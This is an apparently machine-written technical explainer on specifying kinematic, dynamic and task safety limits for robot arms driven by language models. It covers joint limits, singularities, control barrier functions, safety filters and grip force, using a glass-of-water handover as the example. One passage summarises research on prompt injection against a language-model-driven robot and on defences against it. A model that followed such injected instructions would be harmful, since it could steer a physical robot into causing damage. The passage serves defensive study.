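# Kinematic, dynamic and task safety for robots that take instructions in natural language

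## The three requirements and where the division comes from

A language-instructed robot takes an ordinary sentence as its command and works out the motion itself. Older industrial arms repeated a trajectory that an engineer had written in advance, so safety work on them could concentrate on measurable quantities such as joint range and contact force. Those quantities matter just as much for a language-instructed robot, but engineers must also consider whether the task, as the robot's software has interpreted it, is safe to carry out at all.

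A simple example shows most of the difficulties. A robot arm with seven joints stands at a table that holds an open laptop and a glass of water. A person sitting on the far side of the laptop says, "Quickly hand me that glass of water." The request is harmless, but the robot could carry it out in several harmful ways.

### From sentence to motion

Seven numbers, one angle per joint, fix the pose of the whole arm at any moment. Roboticists call this list the configuration and write it q. The gripper at the end of the arm is the end effector. Its position and orientation together take six numbers to describe, so an arm with seven joints has one to spare, and can swing its elbow while the gripper stays where it is. The Jacobian, written J(q), is the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the end effector at a given configuration:

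v = J(q) q̇

Here q̇ is the list of joint speeds and v is the end effector's linear and angular velocity. At some configurations, called singularities, there is a direction in which no joint speeds can move the end effector. For example, when an arm is stretched out straight, its hand cannot move further outward. Torque is the turning force that a motor applies at a joint, measured in newton-metres.

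Several programs sit between the spoken sentence and the motors. In one common arrangement, a large language model chooses from a fixed library of skills, such as moving to a location or grabbing an object. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this arrangement back to the first uses of large language models in robotics. Given the request for water, the model writes a short plan: move to the glass, grab it, move to the person, let go. To do this, the system must work out which object "that glass" refers to. Linking a word to the object, place or measurable quantity it stands for is called grounding. A motion planner then turns each step of the plan into a trajectory, which gives the arm's configuration at every moment of the movement. The controller compares the trajectory with the joint positions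 that the arm's sensors report and computes the torques needed to keep the arm on the trajectory. The motors then apply those torques.

Vision-language-action models shorten this chain. They take camera images and the instruction and output robot motions directly, so one trained network does the work of the language model and much of the planner. One example is OpenVLA (Kim and colleagues), a model with seven billion parameters trained on recorded robot demonstrations. Any program that chooses the robot's next action, whether a trained network or not, is a policy. Few policies control the motors directly. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that systems of this kind mostly output end-effector poses or joint states and leave the torques to a conventional low-level controller.

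Since September 2026, general-purpose models have also been able to drive the arm without robot-specific training. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects the early results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one test, the day after its release, it put a block into a bowl reliably but did badly at fitting puzzle pieces. In another, it succeeded far more often than π0.5, a leading vision-language-action model, but took about 285 times as long per call. Some builders have the smaller vision-language-action model propose short stretches of motion, which the larger general-purpose model accepts or corrects.

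The layers run at very different speeds. The controller in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) checks every joint's position, speed and torque, along with the estimated contact force at the end effector, a thousand times a second. When Zhu and colleagues tried the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna as a safety reviewer, each review took about 20 seconds, or roughly 20,000 of that controller's cycles. A language model can judge whether the glass should go over the laptop, but it is too slow to catch a joint that is about to hit its stop.

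### The three requirements

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide physical safety into three requirements in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of how robots with language models fail.

**Kinematic safety** means that joint positions, velocities and accelerations stay within their limits, and that the arm avoids singularities and collisions with itself. If the person sits at the edge of the arm's reach, delivering the glass by the shortest route straightens the elbow completely, which puts the arm at a singularity. Over the last few centimetres, the elbow has to turn faster and faster to keep the gripper moving outward at the same speed, and a planner that keeps the delivery quick and steady will command a velocity above the joint's limit.

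**Dynamic safety** means that torques and contact forces, in Ma and colleagues' words, "respect actuation capacity and structural constraints". Lifting the glass too quickly can violate this requirement. Two gripper fingers hold the glass by friction alone, so the faster the arm accelerates upward, the harder they must squeeze. Suppose the glass is wet and weighs 0.4 kg, with a friction coefficient of 0.1 (both numbers are illustrative). Each finger must press with about 20 newtons to hold it still, and about 40 to lift it with an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared. If the glass can bear only 30, a lift that quick will either drop it or crack it, even though every joint is well within its range. Ma and colleagues' wording covers motors and structures but not the human body. This is too narrow for an arm next to a seated person, where the limit on contact force must also account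 for what the person can bear.

**Task safety** means that the robot's behaviour does not harm people or property and follows the safety rules of the task. Carrying the open glass over the laptop clearly violates this requirement, even though no joint is near a limit, the grip is firm and the path touches nothing. RoboRisk, a set of safety tests by Zhu and colleagues, contains nearly the same case, in which the robot must put a cup on a coaster and a laptop lies in between. The definition above does not specify whether potential harm counts, but RoboRisk scores a run as harmful if it creates potential harm, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand. By that standard, carrying the glass over the laptop is harmful even if no water spills.

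The wording of the request decides none of this: "quickly" gives no acceleration, and the word "laptop" does not occur.

### Where the division comes from

Ma and colleagues credit the three requirements to *SafeEmbodAI* (Zhang, Braunl and colleagues, 2024), but that paper does not contain them.

The robot in *SafeEmbodAI* has no arm. It is a wheeled machine in a simulator, and the language model GPT-4o steers it towards a red can in a room where soccer balls and other robots may be in the way. The model has two commands at its disposal, Straight (with a distance) and Turn (with an angle). Before a Straight command runs, a program checks it against the readings of the LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light:

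l(θ) − |d| ≥ dist, for every direction θ from −r to r

Here l(θ) is the measured distance to the nearest thing in direction θ, d is the distance the robot is about to travel, and dist is the clearance it must still have afterwards. A Turn command is not checked, because the paper treats turning as safe under all conditions. If a Straight command fails the check, the model tries again, and after three failed retries the mission counts as failed.

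The paper covers no other physical safety, such as joint limits, torques or contact forces. Its main subject is prompt injection, the slipping of malicious instructions into a model's input, and its experiments test defences against that. Under attack, in the room with both fixed and moving obstacles, the robot's score for useful exploration rose from 0.12 to 0.44 when the defences were on. This is some evidence that the defences work, but none that safety has three parts or that these are the right three.

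The most likely explanation is an error in the reference, though an earlier source may exist. Until someone finds one, anyone who uses the division in a requirements document should cite Ma and colleagues for it and should not assume that it is based on a tested framework.

The distinction between kinematics and dynamics is much older than either paper. Kinematics describes motion without regard to forces, while dynamics includes forces and masses. Robotics adopted this distinction. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021), for instance, bounds each joint's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as kinematic constraints, and bounds its torque separately. Kinematic and dynamic safety both compare a measured number with a permitted one, whereas task safety requires "harm" to be defined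 for each kitchen or workshop before anybody can measure it.

### Other ways to cut it

Other researchers have drawn the lines elsewhere, and the differences affect what ends up on a checklist.

Kim and colleagues distinguish action safety, decision safety and human-centred safety. Action safety includes collision avoidance, joint limits and safe contact forces, so it covers kinematic safety, dynamic safety and part of task safety. Decision safety means that the robot's behaviour suits the situation; in one of their examples, a soft toy must not go on a hot stove. Human-centred safety, which has no counterpart in Ma and colleagues' scheme, means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy. If the arm swings the glass towards the person's face at the highest permitted speed and stops well short, it breaks no limit and harms nobody, but the person may flinch and knock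 the glass over. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a robot that never causes a hazard can still feel unsafe, for example because the user could not predict how it would respond to a command.

Recent work most often uses a simpler split, between physical and semantic safety. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) classes collisions and joint and velocity limits as physical, and anything that depends on what objects are and how they relate to each other as semantic. Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as the avoidance of an unsafe set of physical states, and semantic safety as common-sense constraints that geometry alone does not reveal, such as not handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. They add that the line between the two is not sharp, because semantic mistakes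 have physical consequences and physical safety can depend on what things mean. They instead propose a spectrum, on which a constraint is more semantic the more it depends on context and the longer the delay between the violation and the damage. The glass over the laptop is a fairly good example of context dependence, since the danger depends entirely on what is in the glass and what is under it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* keeps the two categories and adds operational safeguards as another layer, on the grounds that no single barrier is perfect.

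*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) groups constraints differently from Ma and colleagues. Joint constraints are limits on position, velocity and torque that generally come from the manufacturer, and breaking them leaves the robot inoperative. The rest are task and operational constraints, which cover obstacles, workspace limits, collisions with other robots and objects, and singularities. This puts torque in the same group as joint position, and singularity avoidance in the same group as obstacle avoidance. Singularity avoidance can reasonably be classed as either a kinematic or a task constraint. A singularity depends only on the configuration q, which makes it kinematic, but it also deprives the robot of control in some direction over the end effector, which carries out the task.

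None of these schemes has an obvious place for a broken sensor. If the elbow sensor reads ten degrees low, the arm can appear to satisfy every kinematic limit and still hit its stop. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers such faults under functional safety, which deals with failed components and faulty software. It describes functional safety, physical safety (unsafe contact) and behavioural safety (unsafe decisions) as stages in the history of the field, each of which adds concerns while the earlier ones remain.

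The table sorts cases from the example by the published definitions. Some placements are a matter of judgement.

| Case | Ma and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow reaches the end of its range | Kinematic | Action | Joint | Physical |
| Arm stretches out straight (singularity) | Kinematic | Action | Task and operational | Physical |
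| Motor exceeds its rated torque | Dynamic | Action | Joint | Physical |
| Forearm strikes the person's hand | Dynamic and task | Action | Task and operational | Physical |
| Open glass passes over the laptop | Task | Decision | No clear place | Semantic |
| Fast but harmless swing startles the person | No clear place | Human-centred | No clear place | Perceived safety |

### Cases that resist sorting

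A collision is hard to place in Ma and colleagues' division because it is both a geometric event, in which the distance between two bodies reaches zero, and a force that can injure someone if it is large enough. Under their definitions, the arm hitting its own base violates kinematic safety, while the arm hitting the laptop has to fall under task safety, although the same distance calculation would catch both. The separation is practical because predicting the two collisions requires different information. A program can predict a self-collision from the arm's configuration and shape alone. To predict a collision with the laptop it needs a camera, and with a person it also needs a guess about where the person will move next. The 2021 work on torque-limited trajectories leaves out arbitrarily moving obstacles for this reason, since nobody can guarantee that a robot will avoid them.

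Contact with a person links the requirements even more closely. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that share a workspace with people, limits the force and pressure on parts of the human body. As *Physical AI* (2026) explains, an annex converts these into speed limits using the moving mass, the contact area and the stiffness of the body part. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) calculates the permitted speeds for each body region. They are generally lower with the constant robot mass that the specification assumes than with the arm's effective mass in its current configuration and direction of motion. So a requirement that exists to prevent harm is based on a force limit, reaches the controller as a speed limit and depends on q, which makes it pointless to assign it to only one of the three kinds.

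Sources also define "harm" differently. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) follows the usual terminology of machine safety, in which harm means physical injury or damage to health, and risk combines the severity of harm with its probability. A ruined laptop counts as harm under Ma and colleagues' task safety but not under this definition. Anyone who copies a definition of harm from a machinery standard into a task-safety requirement will inadvertently exclude such property damage.

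### What the division is good for

The division is useful for assigning work. Kinematic limits come from the manufacturer's data sheet and the shape of the arm, and the joint sensors are enough to check them. Setting dynamic limits requires knowledge of masses, friction, and what the glass and the person can withstand, and the robot needs some way to measure or estimate force. Task limits come from whoever knows the room, and the robot can respect them only if it recognises what is in front of it. The software layers roughly match this division. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) assigns forbidden goals and unsafe sequences to the high-level planner, feasibility to the motion planner, and dynamics constraints to the controller. The match is not exact, because the paper also assigns collision avoidance to the controller.

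The division is much weaker as a guarantee. Ma and colleagues themselves stress that each layer can do its own job correctly while the whole robot behaves unsafely, because information is lost between layers on the way down. The language model's input may have included the laptop when it generated the plan, but the controller receives only a list of configurations, without the laptop's location, and will track them precisely even if they pass over the keyboard. A safety filter just above the motors alters commands that would break a limit, but this does not help if nobody has given it a limit that covers the laptop. A robot can therefore pass separate checks for kinematic, dynamic and task safety and still pose a hazard that nobody has checked.

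It makes sense for a specification to list the same hazard under more than one heading, with a separate requirement under each. A collision between the robot's forearm and the person's hand would then need a minimum distance and a maximum speed near the person, a maximum contact force in case the arm touches them anyway, and a rule for what the arm does with the glass after contact.

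## Writing the kinematic limits: joint range, joint speed and singularities

The kinematic entries in such a specification need the least judgement because the manufacturer has published most of the numbers. We use the Franka Research 3, a seven-joint research arm, as an example of the arm at the table. We first copy the limits on each joint's position, speed, acceleration and jerk, and write each as an inequality. We then add the constraints that involve several joints at once, self-collision and singularities, and turn the whole set into a rule for the next command.

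### Limits on single joints

Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026) gives each joint's range and top speed in degrees, but no acceleration or jerk. Those are in Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, which also gives the ranges and speeds in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees):

| Joint | Range (rad) | Top speed (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.9007 to 2.9007 | 2.62 |
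| 2 | −1.8361 to 1.8361 | 2.62 |
| 3 | −2.9007 to 2.9007 | 2.62 |
| 4 (elbow) | −3.0770 to −0.1169 | 2.62 |
| 5 | −2.8763 to 2.8763 | 5.26 |
| 6 | 0.4398 to 4.6216 | 4.18 |
| 7 | −3.0508 to 3.0508 | 5.26 |

All seven joints share the same limits on acceleration and jerk. For each joint, then:

q_min < q < q_max

|q̇| < q̇_max

|q̈| < 10 rad/s²

|d³q/dt³| < 5,000 rad/s³

Here q̈ is the joint's acceleration, and the last line limits its jerk. If a command breaks any of these limits, the arm aborts the motion.

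A language-instructed robot can easily exceed its joint acceleration limit. A vision-language-action model may issue 15 commands a second, while the arm's control interface runs at 1,000 cycles a second. With a limit of 10 rad/s², a joint's speed may change by only 0.01 rad/s per cycle. If two successive commands differ by 0.5 rad/s and go straight to the arm, they require 500 rad/s². A program between the model and the arm therefore has to spread the change over at least 0.05 seconds.

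The data sheet gives the tool's top speed as 2 m/s, but the interface specification gives 3.0 m/s and, on the same page, 1.7 m/s for the previous model. A specification should therefore name the exact model and document version, and use the lower speed given for that model until the maker explains the difference.

It should also state which limits a safety-rated function monitors, rather than ordinary control software. Franka Robotics lists safety-rated functions for joint speed and for the position and speed of the tool, but none for joint position. It gives each listed function a probability of failure below one in ten million per hour, although certification was still under way in July 2026.

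### Self-collision

Seven joints can all be within range while the gripper presses into the arm's own base. The constraint against this applies to every pair of links that could touch:

d_ij(q) ≥ d_safe

where d_ij(q) is the shortest distance between links i and j in configuration q. A common shortcut is to cover each link with spheres, since the distance between two spheres is just the distance between their centres minus both radii. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* computes the distances in a physics simulator at regular intervals, and makes up for a slower check with a larger d_safe. If two links can close at 1 m/s and the check runs every 20 milliseconds (illustrative numbers), they can come 2 cm nearer between checks, and d_safe has to allow for that.

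Once the gripper has closed on the glass, the glass becomes part of the arm's shape. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) draws a volume around the grasped object and adds points on its surface to those that already cover the arm. It uses the points to avoid obstacles, but a self-collision check could use them too. The method assumes that the object stays fixed in the grip, so a glass that slips or tilts may move outside the volume.

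### Why a straight elbow is a problem

A flat arm with two links, each 0.4 m long, shows what happens near a singularity. Let θ be the bend of the elbow, with θ = 0 for a straight arm. The distance from shoulder to hand is then

r = 0.8 cos(θ/2)

and differentiating gives the elbow speed needed to move the hand outward at speed v:

|θ̇| = v / (0.4 sin(θ/2))

At a hand speed of 0.1 m/s, the elbow has to turn at about 0.35 rad/s when it is bent 90 degrees and at about 5.7 rad/s when it is bent 5 degrees. At zero degrees, no elbow speed is enough. The Franka's elbow would reach its limit of 2.62 rad/s at a bend of about 11 degrees, with the hand 4 mm short of full reach. If "quickly" raises the hand speed to 0.5 m/s, the elbow reaches the same limit at 57 degrees, with the hand 10 cm short of full reach. A faster handover therefore reaches the limit farther inside the workspace, where a person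 might well hold out a hand.

The joint ranges do not prevent this. According to Franka Robotics, the arm reaches its maximum extension with the elbow at −0.467 rad, which is within both the permitted range and the narrower range the company suggests for users who want fixed limits. An engineer could narrow the ranges further, but Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2021) warn in *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* that excluding every singularity this way can be severely restrictive, because singularities also occur well within reach. Universal Robots' *What is a singularity?* (2018) describes two of these in the company's six-joint arms. One is near the column above and below the base, where a slow tool movement can require the base joint to spin very fast. The other occurs anywhere in the workspace when a wrist joint lines up with the plane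 in which the shoulder and elbow turn.

### The manipulability index

To avoid all of these with one constraint, engineers need a number that falls smoothly to zero as the arm approaches any singularity. The usual choice is the manipulability index:

μ(q) = √det( J(q) J(q)ᵀ )

It equals the product of the Jacobian's singular values, which measure how much hand speed the joints can produce in each of the hand's principal directions. If one direction is lost, its factor is zero and so is the product. The constraint is

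μ(q) ≥ ε

for a threshold ε that the engineer chooses.

For the two-link arm, the index is 0.16 |sin θ|, which is 0.16 at a bend of 90 degrees and about 0.014 at 5 degrees. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the elbow must stay bent by at least 18 degrees. This shortens the reach by 1 cm and keeps the elbow below 1.6 rad/s for a hand speed of 0.1 m/s. At 0.5 m/s the elbow would still need 7.9 rad/s, so the threshold cannot replace the limit on joint speed. An engineer also cannot copy ε from another robot, because on a full arm the index multiplies factors for translation and rotation, and its size depends on the arm's dimensions and the units.

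One softer remedy is to use the arm's spare joint to move the elbow to a better place, but this doesn't help when the arm is already at full stretch. Another, used by many controllers, is to add a small constant when inverting the Jacobian, which keeps the computed joint speeds finite. Kurtz and colleagues point out that the hand then follows its path less accurately near the singularity and that the formal guarantees no longer hold. The loss of accuracy matters if the gripper is holding an open glass of water.

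### From a limit to a permitted speed

The inequality q < q_max only describes where the joint may be. To use it on a moving robot, the controller needs to know how fast the joint may go now. A control barrier function supplies this. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, meaning all the states in which the requirement holds, and zero at its edge. For the upper limit of one joint, h is simply the remaining distance:

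h = q_max − q

The control barrier condition limits how quickly h may shrink:

ḣ ≥ −γh

where γ is a gain, in units of one per second. Since q_max is constant, ḣ = −q̇, and the condition becomes a speed limit:

q̇ ≤ γh

With a gain of 5 per second, the joint may approach its limit at up to 1.0 rad/s when it is 0.2 rad away and up to 0.1 rad/s when it is 0.02 rad away. It may move away from the limit as fast as its other limits allow.

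To see why the joint never crosses, multiply h by e^(γt). The derivative of the product is e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), which the condition keeps at zero or above. So the product never decreases, and

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−γt)

A joint that starts inside its range can get ever closer to the limit but cannot reach it.

The same method works for the lower limit, for the distance between two links, and for singularities with h = μ(q) − ε. Each gives one inequality that is linear in the joint speeds. A safety filter collects all the inequalities and, among the commands that satisfy them, looks for the one closest to the policy's. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem, and computers solve one of this size in well under a millisecond.

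### Torque control and braking

This derivation assumes that the controller can set the joint's speed directly. On a torque-controlled arm it sets a torque, which changes the acceleration, and the present speed is the result of earlier commands. The condition q̇ ≤ γh then contains nothing that the controller can still alter. The remedy is to apply the same idea twice. Define a second function,

h₂ = ḣ + γh

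which is positive as long as the joint obeys the speed limit above, and require ḣ₂ ≥ −γ₂h₂. For one joint this gives

q̈ ≤ γγ₂h − (γ + γ₂)q̇

With both gains at 5 per second, a joint moving at 1.0 rad/s towards a limit 0.2 rad away must decelerate at 5 rad/s² or more. Joint range, singularity avoidance and collision avoidance all need this second-order version under torque control.

A motor can brake only so hard, however. Suppose the elbow is 0.02 rad from its stop and moving towards it at 1.0 rad/s. Every inequality in the first list holds, but at the maximum deceleration of 10 rad/s² the joint needs 0.05 rad to stop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, call such a state feasible but not viable. A state is viable only if some sequence of permitted accelerations keeps the robot within its limits for ever after. For a single joint with deceleration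 a, this means roughly

q̇ ≤ √(2ah)

Franka Robotics builds a stricter version into its arm. For the elbow, it assumes a deceleration of only 4.0 rad/s², then subtracts 0.3533 rad/s from the resulting speed. The table compares the speeds permitted as the joint moves towards its upper limit.

| Distance to the limit | Barrier condition, gain 5 per second | Franka's limit for the elbow | Physical limit at 10 rad/s² |
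|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 rad | 2.5 rad/s | 1.65 rad/s | 2.62 rad/s (top speed) |
| 0.2 rad | 1.0 rad/s | 0.91 rad/s | 2.0 rad/s |
| 0.02 rad | 0.1 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s | 0.63 rad/s |

A filter with a gain of 5 would therefore allow elbow speeds above the arm's own limit in all three rows. A gain of 2.4, with the joint limit moved inward by 0.016 rad, keeps the allowed speed below Franka's curve everywhere. Anyone evaluating a filter should ask for this comparison for each joint, because a barrier condition can be mathematically sound and still require more braking than the motors can deliver.

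Self-collision must also be predicted in advance, and no simple formula does this. Zhang and colleagues simulated full braking from three million combinations of joint positions and speeds, and labelled a combination safe only if the arm came to rest without touching itself. A neural network trained on these labels classified new combinations with 99.27% accuracy. They set its threshold to favour recall on the safe class, so it seldom rejects a safe state, but how often it accepts an unsafe one matters more for a safety argument.

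*Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* checks each short stretch of motion in a simulator instead of relying on a learned boundary. Before the robot moves, the simulator runs the stretch followed by a complete stop. If the simulation shows a violation, the robot instead carries out the braking motion that passed the check one step earlier, so a checked stop is always available. The guarantee covers only obstacles whose position and shape the robot already knows.

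### The operational-space barrier controller

Since most policies leave joint motion to a low-level controller, a filter that checks only the end effector does not protect the rest of the arm. Park, Zhang and colleagues built such a filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) and report that the elbow and upper arm still occasionally hit things.

*Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) puts the filter inside the low-level controller, where it can constrain every joint. Operational space is the space of end-effector positions and orientations. The paper addresses how to measure which safe command is closest to the policy's. If the filter minimises the change in joint speeds, the gripper may veer off its path as soon as one joint nears a limit. If it minimises only the change in the gripper's motion, the spare joint may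 move unnecessarily. The paper's quadratic program penalises both changes, with separate weights for the gripper's acceleration and for joint acceleration that does not affect the gripper.

They tested it on a simulated seven-joint Franka Panda while an operator steered the arm towards the edge of each constraint in turn. The arm violated none of the 168 constraints: 14 for joint range, 1 for singularities, 6 to keep the gripper inside a box, 21 for collisions with an obstacle and 126 to keep the whole arm inside a box. With all of them active, the torque version ran at about 3,100 cycles a second, or 1,900 when it included the forces that arise in fast motion. Both rates are fast enough for a controller that needs 1,000 cycles a second.

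Only the first 15 of these constraints are kinematic in Ma and colleagues' sense, and none of the 168 covers self-collision, although the same sphere formula would work for it. Morton and Pavone acknowledge that many constraints, combined with torque limits, can leave the program without a solution. They therefore let it violate constraints at a high penalty, which they say "enforces (but does not guarantee) safety in most cases". The singularity constraint is not guaranteed either. Kurtz and colleagues proved that a controller can always satisfy it when it is the only constraint, but the proof assumes unlimited torque, and three of the Franka's joints can apply only 12 newton-metres.

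Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, ran the controller underneath π0.5 in simulation and measured how often the robot disturbed an object unrelated to its task. Averaged over six conditions, five with a moving object, the rate fell from 65.6% to 49.0%, and task success was 65.2% with the controller and 62.9% without it. In a larger set of scenes with stationary objects, the rate fell from 83.4% but was still 66.9%.

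These results are worse than the simulation's, which had no violations, but most of the gap probably comes from the geometry. Agarwal estimated each object's shape from camera images and kept the controller's published spheres, which don't extend to the open fingertips. Modelling the object with a surrounding sphere instead of a fitted ellipsoid lowered the rate in one condition from 31.7% to 25.8%. If h describes the wrong shape, the controller can keep every h positive and still knock something over. This problem affects joint range and singularities less, since checking them needs no camera.

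Filtering joint speeds is simpler than filtering torques. Wilkinson and colleagues filtered speeds for the whole arm, again with π0.5, and raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. Their guarantee holds only if the low-level controller follows the commanded speeds closely. Morton and Pavone argue that it doesn't in fast motion, when torque limits prevent the arm from reaching the filtered speed. In their test of a rapid back-and-forth movement, the speed filter kept the gripper inside its safe set, but the gripper left its straight path. They recommend torque commands for arms that must be both fast and safe, and slow motion for arms that accept only speed commands. If people may tell the robot to hurry, the specification should state which of these options it uses.

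### ATACOM, a safety layer without a fallback policy

ATACOM (short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") removes unsafe commands in a different way. It changes what a command means, so that any command the policy issues produces a safe motion. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, set out the theory. Each constraint k(q) ≤ 0 gets an extra variable s ≥ 0, called a slack, that turns it into an equation:

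k(q) + s = 0

For the upper limit of one joint, k(q) = q − q_max, and the slack s is the distance left. The combinations of q and s that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. ATACOM allows only motions along this surface, so the joint can advance only as fast as the slack shrinks, and the slack shrinks ever more slowly as it nears zero. For one joint, the effect resembles that of the barrier condition. But ATACOM has no optimisation problem to solve, so it cannot be left without a solution as a quadratic program can, and it needs no separate backup policy. The guarantee weakens when something disturbs the robot. Liu and colleagues show that if the disturbance is bounded, the violation is also bounded, but it may not be zero.

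Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, placed the layer after two general-purpose robot policies. It computes

a_safe = a_drift + a_err + B a_policy

where a_drift compensates for motion the robot would make without any command, a_err brings it back after a violation, and the matrix B reshapes the policy's command to follow the surface. The policy ran at 15 commands a second and the layer at 60, so the layer could react to the arm's new position several times between commands.

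The first policy tested was π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a real Franka Research 3 arm. After training on 300 demonstrations, the arm had to pick up fruit or balls and put them in a box. Without the layer, it frequently hit the table in the easiest task and often knocked over obstacles in the two harder ones. With the layer, every run was safe. The average success rate stayed similar. It rose in the easiest task, where the arm no longer hit the table and could line up its grip better, and fell most clearly in the hardest. Successful runs took 25 seconds on average, up from 23, though in one task the time rose from 23 to 30.

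The constraints in this test were the joint ranges, the edges of the workspace and boxes that the researchers drew by hand around the obstacles. All the violations they describe are collisions, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often π0 would exceed a joint limit.

The second policy, Octo, drove a seven-joint KUKA arm that had to hit an air-hockey puck into a goal. The constraints included joint ranges, the height of the wrist and elbow, and the edges of the table. Over 500 simulated attempts at each stage of training, the robot broke no constraints with the layer and broke them heavily without it, while success rates were similar. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on the physical robot, in which the unfiltered policy's violations grew with more training and it scored less often than the filtered one. All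 the training demonstrations had been safe. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on good training data to keep a policy within its kinematic limits, though it comes from one task and one research group.

### How failures show

A filter that works as designed can still keep the robot from finishing its task. The policy keeps commanding a motion, the filter keeps removing it, and the arm stands still a few centimetres from the glass. Agarwal measured this with a separate filter that guards the gripper, wrist and forearm. The share of runs in which the robot avoided the object but did not finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. One likely reason is that π0.5 plans ten actions at a time and does not observe the filter's corrections until the next batch.

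The symptoms are more abrupt near a singularity. *Singularity*, a page in Universal Robots' manual, warns that the arm can stop or make very sudden and fast movements when entering or leaving one, and advises users to set safety limits on the elbow's speed and acceleration. A bystander would see the gripper move slowly while the elbow or base swings round quickly. The elbow could hit the seated person, and a speed limit on the gripper alone gives no protection against that.

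Some controllers stop the arm near a singularity, and not always at a predictable distance from it. In *Singularity threshold during EGM*, a thread on robot maker ABB's forum, a user steering an arm from an external program reports that it faulted as "close to singularity" sometimes about 25 degrees away and sometimes only 3. Someone pointed out in reply that the arm has more than one singularity, which may explain the spread. A requirement such as "keep joint 3 at least 10 degrees from straight" would miss the others, whereas the manipulability index covers them all.

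Filters also differ in what they do when no command satisfies every constraint. Morton and Pavone's controller allows a small violation, the method with simulated braking stops the arm, and Agarwal's filter sends the arm the policy's original command and records the event. Agarwal's filter therefore gives no protection when the constraints are hardest to meet, and the user would notice nothing until the arm hit something. A specification should name the fallback and require a log entry each time the filter uses it.

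A protective stop, in which the robot's safety system halts the arm, takes time and distance. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* lists adjustable limits on both. Franka Robotics gives a worst-case position accuracy of 50 mm for its arm's stopping functions, although the arm repeats a position to within 0.1 mm in normal use. With that accuracy, a safety-rated stop cannot ensure that the glass stays 30 mm clear of the laptop's edge. A stop triggered by a joint limit may also leave the glass above the keyboard with the water still sloshing.

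## Writing the dynamic limits: motor torque and contact force

The kinematic limits leave out forces, which affect whether the water stays in the glass during such a stop. Dynamic safety needs separate limits on the torque in each joint, the gripper's force, and how hard the arm may press against a person.

### The equation of motion

One equation connects the arm's motion to the torques that its motors must apply:

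τ = M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + G(q) + τ_ext

The mass matrix M(q) gives the torque needed to accelerate the joints. It depends on the configuration, because an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. The second term covers centrifugal and Coriolis effects, which arise because the moving links pull on one another. It grows with the square of the speed, so it matters little in slow motion. G(q) is the torque needed to hold the arm up against gravity. The last term, τ_ext, is the torque that contact adds. If the end effector presses on something with force F, then

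τ_ext = J(q)ᵀ F

so the Jacobian that converts joint speeds into hand speed also converts hand force into joint torques. The requirement itself is one line per joint:

|τ_i| ≤ τ_i,max

A heavier load or a longer reach takes more torque. A 2 kg bottle held 0.7 m out from the shoulder adds 2 × 9.81 × 0.7, or about 13.7 N·m, at the shoulder joint. Lifting it with an acceleration of 5 m/s² raises that to 20.7 N·m. The Franka's three 12 N·m joints could not supply that, but they are in the wrist, much closer to the bottle. A glass of water weighing 0.3 kg adds 2.1 N·m at the shoulder, so the torque limits matter less for this handover than for a heavy jug, a sudden reversal or a collision.

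The simulated braking check in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* also covers torque, which the simulator reads at every joint 240 times per simulated second. The result depends on the masses in the simulation, and the paper suggests subtracting a safety margin from the manufacturer's torque limits to compensate for errors. For an arm that takes spoken requests, the margin should also cover the heaviest object someone might ask for, because the simulator cannot otherwise account for an object that is heavier than expected, such as a full jug.

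### How hard to grip the glass

Each finger's friction can carry at most μ_f N, where N is the force with which the finger presses and μ_f is the friction coefficient. Two fingers lifting a mass m with upward acceleration a must therefore satisfy

2 μ_f N ≥ m (g + a)

For a 0.3 kg glass and a friction coefficient of 0.4 (illustrative numbers), each finger must press with about 3.7 N to hold the glass still and about 5.6 N to lift it at 5 m/s². "Quickly" has raised the necessary grip by half. There is also an upper limit, N_max, set by what the glass can bear, and combining the two gives the fastest permissible lift:

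a ≤ 2 μ_f N_max / m − g

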